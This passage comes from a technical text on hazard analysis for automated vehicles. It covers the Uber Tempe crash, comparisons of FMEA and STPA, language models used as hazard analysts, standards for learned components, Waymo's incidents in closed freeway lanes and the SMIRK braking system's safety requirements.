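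The entries about beliefs are partly guesswork, as they often are in a CAST, because investigators can record what people did more easily than what they thought. The entry about Uber's managers is better supported. Uber knew that people cross away from marked crossings, because it trained its operators to expect this, yet its software could not assign such a crossing to a pedestrian as a goal. The criticism of Uber is therefore hard to dismiss as hindsight.

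The three analyses expose different hazards and lead to different requirements:

| Analysis | Hazard | Missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Five whys, operator | The car drives itself while nobody watches the road | The car shall alert the operator and her supervisor when she looks away for more than a few seconds |
| Five whys, software | The car is closer to a person than its stopping distance | The software shall keep an object's past positions when its classification changes |
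| CAST | The car closes on a person when neither the software nor the operator is ready to brake | Uber shall not remove a safeguard until it has shown that another one covers the same danger |

The requirement about past positions is the easiest to implement and test, and a team repairing the software could find it in an afternoon with five whys. A CAST takes longer and can end in findings that nobody knows how to test, such as "inadequate safety culture". Here its advantage is showing Uber's decisions together. Managers had a reason for switching off the Volvo's brake, engineers had one for delaying emergency braking, and a simpler tablet seemed to make the second operator unnecessary. Each decision relied on the remaining operator, and neither chain of whys covers how many others did too.

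Uber eventually made changes of all three kinds. It began keeping the objects' past positions, installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away, and went back to two people per car. To let the Volvo's emergency brake stay on during tests, it also moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system has priority when both command the brakes. A rule against removing a safeguard without a replacement would have given Uber a reason to solve those two problems before the crash.

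## How complete a hazard analysis is: what comparisons of methods show

After the crash in Tempe, anyone could check whether Uber's engineers had allowed for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a marked crosswalk. But before a crash, a team that has listed 20 hazards can't tell whether it has missed one or 180, because nobody has a complete list to compare against.

### What "complete" could mean

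Hazards defined as states of the whole car are fairly easy to list completely, since an emergency braking system has only two main ones. Published comparisons mostly count more detailed items, such as failures, unsafe commands and their causes, and the number of these depends on how finely the analyst divides them. An analyst can list "the camera fails" as one cause, or list the lens, the connector and the cable as three, so a longer list may just describe the same causes in more detail.

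A team can at least show that it asked every question in its method, such as those about STPA's four types of unsafe control action, even if it answered some badly.

Another option is to compare the lists of hazards that different analyses produce. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, settle for this because they think risks "can never be fully known". Heavy overlap between two analyses is mildly reassuring, though both may have missed the same hazards. If they barely overlap, at least one of them has missed a lot. The remaining option is to wait for things to go wrong and check whether they were on the list, which is slow and, for car crashes, unacceptable.

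### One collision avoidance system, two lists

The FMEA worksheet that Sulaman and colleagues wrote for a collision avoidance system was half of such a comparison. It has 21 entries. An earlier STPA of the same system has 22, and the two lists together contain 30 distinct entries. The text and the mapping table divide up the 30 differently:

| | Text | Mapping table |
|---|---|---|
| In both lists | 13 | 11 |
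| Only in the STPA | 9 | 11 |
| Only in the FMEA | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The difference arises because two of the STPA entries are broad enough to match two FMEA entries each, so 13 FMEA entries match only 11 STPA entries. The 9 in the text apparently comes from subtracting 13 from 22, but 11 STPA entries have no match. The paper's percentages support 11. The paper classes 18 percent of the STPA-only entries as errors in the interaction of components, which is 2 out of 11, and no whole number out of 9 gives 18 percent.

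Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can estimate how many entries two lists have missed. The FMEA matched 11 of the 22 STPA entries, or half. If it found half of all the entries there are to find, its own 19 (after merging the two pairs) are half of about 38. The two lists together contain 30, so about 8 entries are in neither. The true total is probably higher than 38, because the method assumes that every entry is equally easy to find. Some entries are obvious and turn up in both lists, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

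The estimate also depends on which entries count as the same. The mapping treats "erroneous radar and camera" in the FMEA as different from "incorrect input from object detection system" in the STPA, although the STPA gives a malfunctioning camera or radar as a cause. It also separates a brake controller that fails to activate the brakes from a missing brake signal. If we count both pairs as matches, the overlap rises to 13, the total falls to 28 and the estimate drops from 38 to 32. On the other hand, the mapping pairs frequent system restarts with a missing signal to apply the brakes, which is a doubtful match.

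Hardly any of the 30 entries would meet the strict criteria for a hazard, even though Sulaman and colleagues adopt Leveson's definition. For example, a missing warning signal is an unsafe command, and a failed gear change is a component failure. The totals of 21 and 22 are therefore weak evidence of which analysis found more dangerous states of the car.

Three of the entries found only by STPA describe unnecessary automatic braking, one of the brake's two main hazards. All three come from the column for commands given too early. The FMEA has no such column, and its closest row concerns a system that keeps running when it should stop. The paper uses false brake activation as an example when it explains how FMEA works, but no row of the FMEA worksheet lists it.

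Eight of the FMEA's entries had no match in the STPA results, including a failed switch to manual braking, a slow operating system and an attacker posing as a sensor. Five of the eight have the highest severity rating. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) had suggested that STPA helps analysts with limited experience find "a complete set of catastrophic hazards". The later paper repeats the suggestion, but the high-severity entries in its own table count against it.

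Neither list contains any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it warns the driver and lets her take over the braking. Both analyses missed the obvious possibility that she might not brake because she expects the car to do it.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results and complement each other, with STPA giving more detailed causes. The methods do seem to complement each other, but it is much harder to attribute particular findings to either one, because different people did the two analyses. Armin Beer, a consultant with some 20 years of industrial experience, did the FMEA without looking at the STPA results. The STPA analysts had at most five years' experience in the field. Beer had worked on security testing, so perhaps he would have thought of the attacker with any method.

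### How much depends on the team

One way to check how complete a hazard analysis is would be to have two teams apply the same method to the same system. Nada Shebl and her colleagues did this in two hospitals of one English health trust, where each team carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Potts and colleagues, the teams described the process similarly but identified only a few of the same failures, and they rated the severity of those differently.

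This weakens comparisons like the one on the collision avoidance system. If two teams using FMEA produce mostly different lists, then different lists from an FMEA and an STPA are no evidence that the methods differ.

A follow-up, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), compared the teams' findings with 22 relevant incidents from three years of the trust's reports. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 cases. Of the nine they missed, two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route, and the other seven were omitted doses.

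The list missed 9 of the 22 incidents (41 percent) because it lacked two rows. Adding one of them, "the patient does not get the dose", would have raised the score from 13 to 20. HAZOP's guide word "no" or STPA's "not given" would have prompted that row almost automatically. The comparison is biased, since staff report only the incidents they notice, and an omitted dose may be easier to notice than a slightly wrong one. Still, this is the only study here that checks a list against events rather than against another list, so I would give it more weight than its 22 incidents might suggest.

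Potts and colleagues compared two methods, using a different team for each. Two groups of five people, with matching professions, analysed a clinic service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks in six hours, including lunch. The other used SWIFT, structured brainstorming based on "what if" questions, and listed 61 in two hours. Fewer than half of the risks on each list had a match on the other. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which if anything should have made their lists more alike. The lists also overlapped little with the risks that earlier investigations, staff interviews and board meetings had identified.

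The researchers had trouble deciding what counted as a match. Two of them compared the lists independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added a category for partial matches and discussed their differences. For example, "Unaware of patient transport needs" partly matches a failure to identify a patient's special requirements. Any percentage of overlap in this literature depends on similar judgements.

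Discussion within a team can also change the list of failure modes. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, a facilitator listed 34 failure modes and sent them to the team for individual scoring. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. When the team met, it removed two failure modes and added four.

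### An experiment that rotated the groups

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner better separated the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), they divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each method was used once on every system, so a strong group or an easy system could not favour one method throughout. The students had two hours of training per method and up to two hours for each analysis, and wrote down the software safety requirements they found.

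| Method | "Recall" | Coverage of types | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |

Recall normally means the share of all existing requirements that a method finds, but here it is the number of requirements from one method divided by the total from all three. The three figures add up to exactly 1, so either no requirement was found by more than one method, which is hard to believe, or the total counts duplicates separately. If duplicates are counted separately, three methods that all found the same ten requirements would each score 0.33, even if those ten were all there was to find.

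The score therefore measures how much each group wrote, with no deduction for trivial or wrong requirements. STPA groups wrote nearly twice as much as fault tree groups, a statistically significant difference, though it is based on nine group reports.

Coverage comes closer to measuring completeness, because it counts the different types of requirement found, such as those concerning missing input or missing feedback, and repeating a type does not raise the score. But the list of types comes partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which STPA analysts also use to look for causes. This favors STPA, and its lead over FMEA on this measure is small.

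The STPA groups produced the most requirements per minute, about 45 percent more than the fault tree groups, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient because it took longest. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so some may have run out of time. The participants were all beginners, and the ranking could be different for engineers experienced with fault trees.

### Comparisons that rest on judgement

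Some comparisons do not count what each method finds. Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied four methods to automatic emergency braking. (FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, looks at how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine into an accident.) They evaluated the methods with a model from research on technology adoption, which predicts whether people will take up a tool based on factors such as how useful and easy to use they expect it to be. That may help a manager choose a method the staff will use, but a method that is easy to use can still miss many hazards.

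Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask what happens if each of a system's functions is lost or goes wrong. They focused on systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems, and judged the methods on their procedures, their treatment of interactions and the requirements they produce. They prefer STPA, which is plausible because analysts who consider functions one at a time have little reason to look for two functions that work correctly but conflict. However, they based this preference on reasoning and did not measure how many requirements either method misses.

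### Language models as analysts

A language model seems well suited to hazard analysis because much of the work is filling in tables, and boredom doesn't affect it. Researchers can also run it repeatedly on the same system, which is expensive to do with human analysts.

In an early study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of an emergency brake and of a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but thought it might outperform human experts in a carefully designed collaboration. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant but less comprehensive. Models have improved so much that the study is now mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off between relevance and breadth is still worth checking for.

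The largest recent test is *SAFARI* (2026), by Wu, Wang and colleagues. It contains 3,000 cases from real HARAs in the car industry, all about one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. Nine models received a driving scenario and had to describe the hazardous event and who was at risk, then rate the event. Their answers were judged against what certified engineers had written.

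The models were poor at rating. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A simple set of hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them underrate hazards more often, which is a dangerous error. Of the cases the engineers rated A, B or C, the share that the models rated QM rose from 15 to 41 percent across the nine models.

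In one case, a car is already slowing from 40 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this C1 because the driver has room to react. The model rated it C3, which raised the ASIL from B to D. The engineers' rating seems right here, but engineers' ratings can't be treated as fact in general. Two reviewers agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, much closer agreement than in the workshop by Khastgir and colleagues, where groups of experts differed by up to three levels. But reviewing an existing rating is easier than producing one from scratch. Without a score for engineers given only the information the models had, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models' errors.

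The scores that Wu and colleagues report only partly support their conclusion that models write plausible hazard descriptions. The models nearly always identified the right people at risk, but the best score for matching the engineers' causal chain was 0.20 out of 1. That low score may be partly unfair, since in one example the model loses credit for omitting that the road runs downhill, which the scenario as printed does not mention.

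None of this measures completeness, because the model is given the malfunction and the situation. A model could get every case right and still fail to identify any situation that nobody had described to it. Studies that check only whether a model's output is correct have the same limit. For instance, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *SAMD* 95 percent accuracy for the attack scenarios their tool generates for medical devices. That figure would not change if the tool left out half of the scenarios.

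The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the model being thorough. It asks the model to list the controllers and control actions, then creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees a full table, but only for the controllers the model listed.

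Researchers used models from five companies to analyze an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The count usually varied by 12 percent or less between repeat runs of a single model, so a model can give consistent counts and still list about a quarter as many actions as another. The researchers had no reference list of hazards for the three systems, so it is unknown whether Claude Sonnet 4's longer lists include more dangers or just finer distinctions.

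Their coverage score comes from searching the output for keywords connected with 21 principles for the tool's own conduct, such as giving measurable constraints and not inventing standards. An analysis of the brake could therefore score well even if it never mentioned cyclists.

More unusually, the paper also applies STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in this analysis include the model, the software that checks the model's output and the engineer in charge. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The researchers derived eight further principles from these hazards, then tested whether the tool would derive the same eight when it analysed its own design. A strong pair of models recovered all eight, and a weaker pair recovered three.

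The instructions to the models already contained the eight principles, which makes this result less impressive. When Tetteh and colleagues tested the weaker pair without any principles, it mentioned six of the eight, twice as many as with the full set. Copying therefore can't fully explain the results, but the score clearly doesn't measure what the instructions contribute. In an earlier run, coverage rose to all eight only with the full set, but the researchers report that this jump disappeared when they repeated the test with the models' randomness turned down.

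Matching was a problem here too. An early version of the tool compared two models' lists by identifier and reported total disagreement whenever the models had named the same controller differently. Comparing shared words worked better, but for most kinds of entry its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meanings.

Sulaman and colleagues hoped that experienced analysts would eventually compile a comprehensive list of hazards to use as a benchmark. Such a list would help, but it would contain only the hazards those analysts had thought of. Checking against real incidents, as Shebl and her colleagues did, avoids this problem, and researchers could easily do the same with language models. The incidents would have to be more recent than the model's training data, because a model trained on reports of the Tempe crash can list a pedestrian pushing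 a bicycle as a hazard without analysing anything.

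## Hazards when a component is learned

When a carmaker replaces hand-written detection software with a trained model, it already has a list of hazards for the old car. For an emergency brake, the main hazards are getting too close to an object and braking when nothing is ahead. Engineers disagree about how much of this analysis they can reuse. The team can keep its safety goals and concentrate on the detector if learned components only add new causes of old hazards, but it has to redo the analysis if they create new hazards.

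For the brake, the evidence suggests that a learned component adds new causes of existing hazards rather than new hazards. These causes behave differently from broken parts, so a team that looks for them in the usual way can easily miss them.

### From functional insufficiency to harm

ISO 21448 describes how a car can hurt someone when nothing in it is broken. The chain starts with a functional insufficiency. This may be in the specification, if nobody required the detector to find people in dark coats, or in the performance, if the detector was required to find them but does it badly. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it, such as a man in a dark coat at dusk. The detector then misses him, and the car behaves hazardously by not braking. He is harmed only if he is in the car's path and neither he nor a driver reacts in time.

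Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, give an example in which a pedestrian is about to step out between parked cars:

| Link in the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain them |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian is in a hidden area |
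| Hazardous behaviour | The car stays in its lane at a speed that leaves no time to slow down |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian |

They call the potential injury the hazard. Under Leveson and Thomas's definitions, the injury is the loss, and the hazard is the car going too fast to stop for someone who steps into its path.

Some circumstances cause the car to make mistakes, while others make its mistakes more dangerous. The colour of a pedestrian's coat may cause the camera to miss them, but it doesn't affect the stopping distance. Ice lengthens the stopping distance even if the camera works perfectly. Heavy rain can both cause the camera to miss a pedestrian and lengthen the stopping distance, so analysts have to consider it once for each effect.

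ISO 26262 addresses hazards that start with a malfunction, which a mechanic can often fix by replacing a part. But if a learned detector misses pedestrians in dark coats, replacing it with an identical one won't help, because the original was already working as trained.

Hand-written software can have functional insufficiencies too, like the braking software that always assumes a dry road. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, deals specifically with AI. It defines an AI model as one that makes predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises what ISO/PAS 8800 adds to the two older standards. Developers link each safety requirement for the model to requirements for its data, look for gaps in the data that could affect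 safety, and monitor the model once it is on the road. If they change the model, it needs approval again before release. In the example of the hidden pedestrian, Nolte and colleagues derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that a team has analysed the whole system, listed its hazards and written safety requirements before work on the AI model starts. This order fits the view that learned components add new causes of existing hazards rather than new hazards, though it may only reflect how the committees divided up the work.

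### Why a missed detection is not a hazard

A missed detection is an error inside one component, and whether it endangers anyone depends on how long it lasts and where the car is at the time. Suppose a driverless car approaches a parked van at 50 km/h. It normally brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and stops 2 metres short of the van. Braking starts half a second after detection, so the car has to detect the van from 57 metres away. If it detects the van later, it can brake harder, at up to 8 m/s². The detector processes ten camera images, or frames, per second.

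| Frames missed in a row | Distance when the misses start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 metres | None, because the detector finds the van again before the car has to react |
| 1 | 57 metres | The car starts braking 1.4 metres late |
| 10 | 57 metres | The car has to brake at 2.8 m/s² instead of 2 |
| 30 | 57 metres | The car hits the van at 27 km/h |
| 17 | 8 metres, when the car has slowed to 18 km/h | The car releases the brakes and rolls into the van at 18 km/h |

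A hazardous error sequence is a sequence of errors that leads to hazardous behaviour. The sequence of 30 misses that starts at 57 metres is hazardous, but the one that starts at 100 metres is not. Near the van, even 17 misses are enough to cause a crash, although at a lower speed.

An emergency brake has much less room for error because it brakes only at the last moment. With full braking from the same speed, it has to react 21 metres from the van to stop 2 metres short of it. One missed frame then uses up 1.4 of those 2 metres, and after three missed frames the car hits the van at 21 km/h. A detector that is good enough for a car that brakes early can therefore be too unreliable for an emergency brake.

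Many systems also have a tracker, which keeps a record of objects between frames. Suppose the tracker drops an object on the fifth consecutive frame in which the detector misses it, and supplies correct positions until then. A detector that finds the van in every fifth frame misses 80 percent of the frames, but the brake controller always has the van's position. Another detector misses only 20 of the 100 frames in a ten-second approach, but misses them all in a row. The second detector is more dangerous here despite its much lower miss rate, because it leaves the controller without the van's position for 1.6 seconds.

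The tracker's memory also keeps false detections. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a van in a single frame, the tracker will report a van to the controller for half a second, and the controller may brake for it.

Misses tend to come in runs because successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever hid the van in one frame is likely to hide it in the next. A miss rate measured on unrelated photographs therefore gives little idea of how long the runs will be. If each miss were independent, a detector that misses one frame in ten would miss three given frames in a row only one time in 1,000, and ten in a row one time in 10 billion.

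Engineers can find hazardous error sequences by working backwards from a failure to brake. They work out what the controller must have received from the tracker, and then what the tracker must have received from the detector. They can do this because people wrote the controller and the tracker as explicit rules. They usually have to stop at a learned detector, because no readable rule determines which images will make it miss a van. Instead, they test the detector in many conditions and count how often dangerous runs occur.

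ISO 21448 expects engineers to identify triggering conditions, which can be hard to do for a learned component. A detector may miss a van because of the wall behind it, or because of some combination of light and background that nobody can describe. Engineers may know that long runs of misses are ten times as common at dusk without knowing why. They can then estimate the risk and keep the car off the road at dusk, but this knowledge is much less useful for repairing the detector.

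### The case for keeping the same hazards

Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz, argue that a team can assess hazards and risks by looking only at the car's behaviour. A broken circuit, a sensor with too short a range, a poor AI model and a gap in the specification can all make a car pass parked vans too fast. The safety goal of preventing collisions with pedestrians is the same in each case. Once the team has set that goal, specialists can use the standard that covers each kind of cause to look for it.

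The example of the hidden pedestrian supports this argument. If nobody has specified that people may be standing between parked cars, developers will leave them out of the rules or the training data, and the car will drive too fast whether its behavior is programmed or learned. Nolte and colleagues say that much of the difficulty people attribute to AI comes from the open world, where no developer can foresee every situation a car will meet.

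This is a position paper with an invented example, so it does not show that teams who work this way find more hazards. Part of the conclusion also follows from the definition of a hazard as a state of the whole car, which excludes anything that happens inside a detector.

A stronger reason to accept it is that a car can only brake, accelerate or steer, so even a bizarre detection error produces a familiar kind of bad driving. Learned detectors make errors that no human driver would make, such as mistaking a person in an advertisement on a bus for a pedestrian. An analyst who has considered unnecessary braking can list that hazard without having thought of the advertisement, but she needs to think of it, or something like it, to find the cause.

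Nolte and colleagues accept that some risks are specific to AI. Engineers cannot inspect a large model the way they inspect the structure of ordinary software, and a slight change in its input can change its output greatly. The training data may also lack something the car will meet on the road. These problems affect how often a hazard occurs and how hard its causes are to find.

### The case for analysing learned components separately

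A QM rating in a HARA means that ordinary good practice is enough for a component. Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that teams often take the rating to mean that the component cannot endanger anyone and then exclude it from further safety analysis, which can be a serious mistake for learned components.

One example is a driver assistance feature that steers the car while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It should work only on motorways, and a perception system with learned components checks whether the car is on one. If the car is on a smaller road beside the motorway, the system may mistake that road for the motorway and offer to take over. If the driver accepts, the car may steer out of its lane and into another vehicle.

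| | ISO 26262 analysis | ISO 21448 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | Not part of the rating |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM, no safety measures required | The team must assess the remaining risk |
| Outcome feared | Collision with another vehicle | Collision with a vehicle or object |

ISO 21448 requires a team to investigate further whenever someone could get hurt and the situation is not generally controllable, even if the situation is rare. In a HARA, rarity can be a reason to stop. Here, the low exposure rating led to a QM rating, whereas E3 would have given ASIL A. A low exposure rating may suit most drivers, but a commuter whose road runs beside a motorway is in this situation every day. The HARA also justifies the QM rating by the driver's responsibility for using the feature correctly, which is a weak reason when the car has just indicated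 that the feature is available.

The example is good evidence that a QM rating can hide a dangerous error, but poor evidence that learned components bring new hazards. In both analyses, the outcome is an ordinary collision, and a hand-written program that compares satellite positions with a map can also confuse two parallel roads. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high, so their example shows only that a team would have to check whether it is.

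The recommendation to analyse learned components anyway is sensible. A learned component can meet every requirement that follows from a HARA and still mistake one road for another, because a HARA is not designed to find gaps in training data.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and a team can follow both. Nolte and colleagues want one hazard analysis for the whole car, followed by specialised searches for causes. Abbaspour and colleagues want to make sure that nobody skips the specialised search because of a low rating.

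### Where new hazards could come from

New hazards are more likely to come from what learned components allow a system to do. Without them, it would be hard to build a car that drives itself through a city. The designers of such a car have to prevent states that the designers of an emergency brake did not have to consider, such as the car driving itself while the person responsible for it watches a phone, as happened in Tempe. This hazard comes from automating a person's job, and it would exist even if all the software were hand-written.

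A fleet may also have hazards that a single car does not. Human drivers make different mistakes, but a thousand cars with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same night. If they all stop in front of one fire station, the result is worse than a thousand separate stops across the country. An analyst who draws the system boundary around one car will miss this hazard. Shared software causes it whether or not the software was trained, but a learned component makes it harder to predict which situation will make the whole fleet fail.

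### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to keep them off the state's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the date as 5 November. Another car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

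Waymo's cars had done similar things in the spring, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, in six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating the software in June and resumed on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

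The facts about the Highway 101 closure fit the chain in ISO 21448 only partly:

| | What is known | What is not publicly established |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None occurred. A car could have killed a worker, a passenger or another driver. | How close the cars came to anyone |
| Hazard | A car drives at speed in a lane closed for construction | How fast the cars were going |
| Triggering condition | An active construction closure | Which feature of it misled the cars, such as the signs, the cones or the lighting |
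| Functional insufficiency | In May, the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers, or both | Whether the same shortfalls were behind the November entries, and whether a learned component was responsible |

Driving in a closed lane is a hazard even when the lane is empty, because a crew could have been in it. In this sense, a hazard is a state of one car. The DMV used the word for a whole service with an unacceptable risk when it called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

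Engineers need to know which insufficiency was responsible because each needs a different repair. If the cars did not recognise the construction zone, more training examples of cones and signs might help. If they recognised it but treated another danger as more urgent, better recognition would not help, and engineers would have to correct how the software prioritises dangers. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank in the published report.

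Other Waymo recalls show that detecting something is not enough for a car to respond to it safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights were off. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so a missed detection is not the obvious explanation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that on Friday, 20 November 2026, Waymo announced both the recall over closed freeway lanes and another over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

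Waymo's June update addressed both possible shortfalls and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down reduces the harm once the hazard has occurred, even if engineers have misunderstood why the car entered. However, this measure does not help when a car has missed every sign of the closure.

The new incidents show that the update did not solve the problem. Judging whether it helped would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered, and how many they entered, before and after the update. Eleven entries in six weeks could be a lower or higher rate than in the spring, depending on how many closures the cars encountered in each period.

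After the DMV's order, Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other cities. This took freeways out of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive, and so removed the hazard there without anyone having to know its cause. ABC News reports that to return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. To do that, Waymo will probably have to know whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and drove in anyway.

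## Safety requirements for a learned component

An engineer writing a requirement for a learned detector to recognise construction zones would have to specify at what distance, in what weather and how often the detector must succeed.

With hand-written software, engineers refine a requirement until a programmer can implement each piece and a reviewer can compare the code with it. This doesn't work for "detect every pedestrian", because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues point out in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that machine learning is attractive for such problems because it can find a solution without a detailed specification. No detector finds every pedestrian, so no carmaker could meet the requirement as written.

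Engineers therefore replace it with a claim about performance. In a simplified version of the formula that Burton and colleagues use, the claim is

$$P(G \mid A) > p$$

where $A$ is a set of assumptions about the conditions, $G$ a guarantee about the detector's output and $p$ the target. For example, if it is daylight and a pedestrian is standing within 50 metres ($A$), the detector reports her position to within half a metre ($G$) in more than 93 percent of images ($p$).

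A detector that always produces the same output from the same image can still have a probability of failure, because the images it receives vary. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines this probability as the model's share of wrong answers when each possible input is weighted by how often it occurs in use. It therefore depends on driving conditions as well as the detector. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians it encounters are out at night, it misses 2.9 percent overall, and if half of them are, it misses 10.5 percent.

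The training data also need requirements, because they largely serve as the component's specification. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues go further and say that the training data "represent the specification". They were developing a detector that stops a factory robot arm when a person comes near.

A requirement such as "include partly hidden pedestrians" may be too vague. Burton and colleagues trained a network on street photographs and then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian. Ten of the network's internal channels responded to the lower body in 80 to 85 percent of cases when it was visible, but in only 5 to 25 percent when it was covered. A count of missed pedestrians would not have shown that the network responds to legs. If it depends heavily on them, it matters whether the pedestrians in the data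 have their legs hidden, as behind a pushchair, or their upper bodies, as under a low branch.

### SMIRK, from hazard to data

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete derivation of the safety requirements for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The derivation follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety argument, the requirements, the data, the training, the testing of the model and its integration into the system. Together they produce 34 documents to support the claim that the learned component is safe enough.

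SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that is less than 4 seconds, a trained detector uses the latest camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, and the result passes checks by an anomaly detector and a few fixed rules, SMIRK brakes at full force.

| Level | Requirement or hazard |
|---|---|
| Hazards | SMIRK misses a pedestrian, or brakes for something that is not one |
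| Whole system | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Learned component | Identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds, and reject false detections that do not resemble the training data |
| Performance | Six numerical limits, for example on misses and false detections |
| Robustness | Identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance |
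| Data | Twenty requirements, for example that the images show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away and from every angle, and that the box drawn around each one is at most 10 percent too large |

The data requirements fall into four groups, which cover whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The developers generated the images with scripts that varied the pedestrian's speed, direction and distance. They had eight simulated human figures and used three for training, two for their own tests and the remaining three for a final test by engineers who had not worked on the model. The final test gave these results:

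| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

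The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. The percentages in the first row are too low because the calculation divides by all images, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian. When a pedestrian was present, the detector alone succeeded 99.9 percent of the time and the combination 98.0 percent.

The developers took the 93 percent threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK worked with it. They took the 4-second threshold from an earlier design and compared it with braking distances. Because they did not calculate these main thresholds from the hazard, a reader can trace each requirement up to a hazard but cannot work out why 93 percent is enough and 90 percent would not be.

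### What the anomaly detector costs

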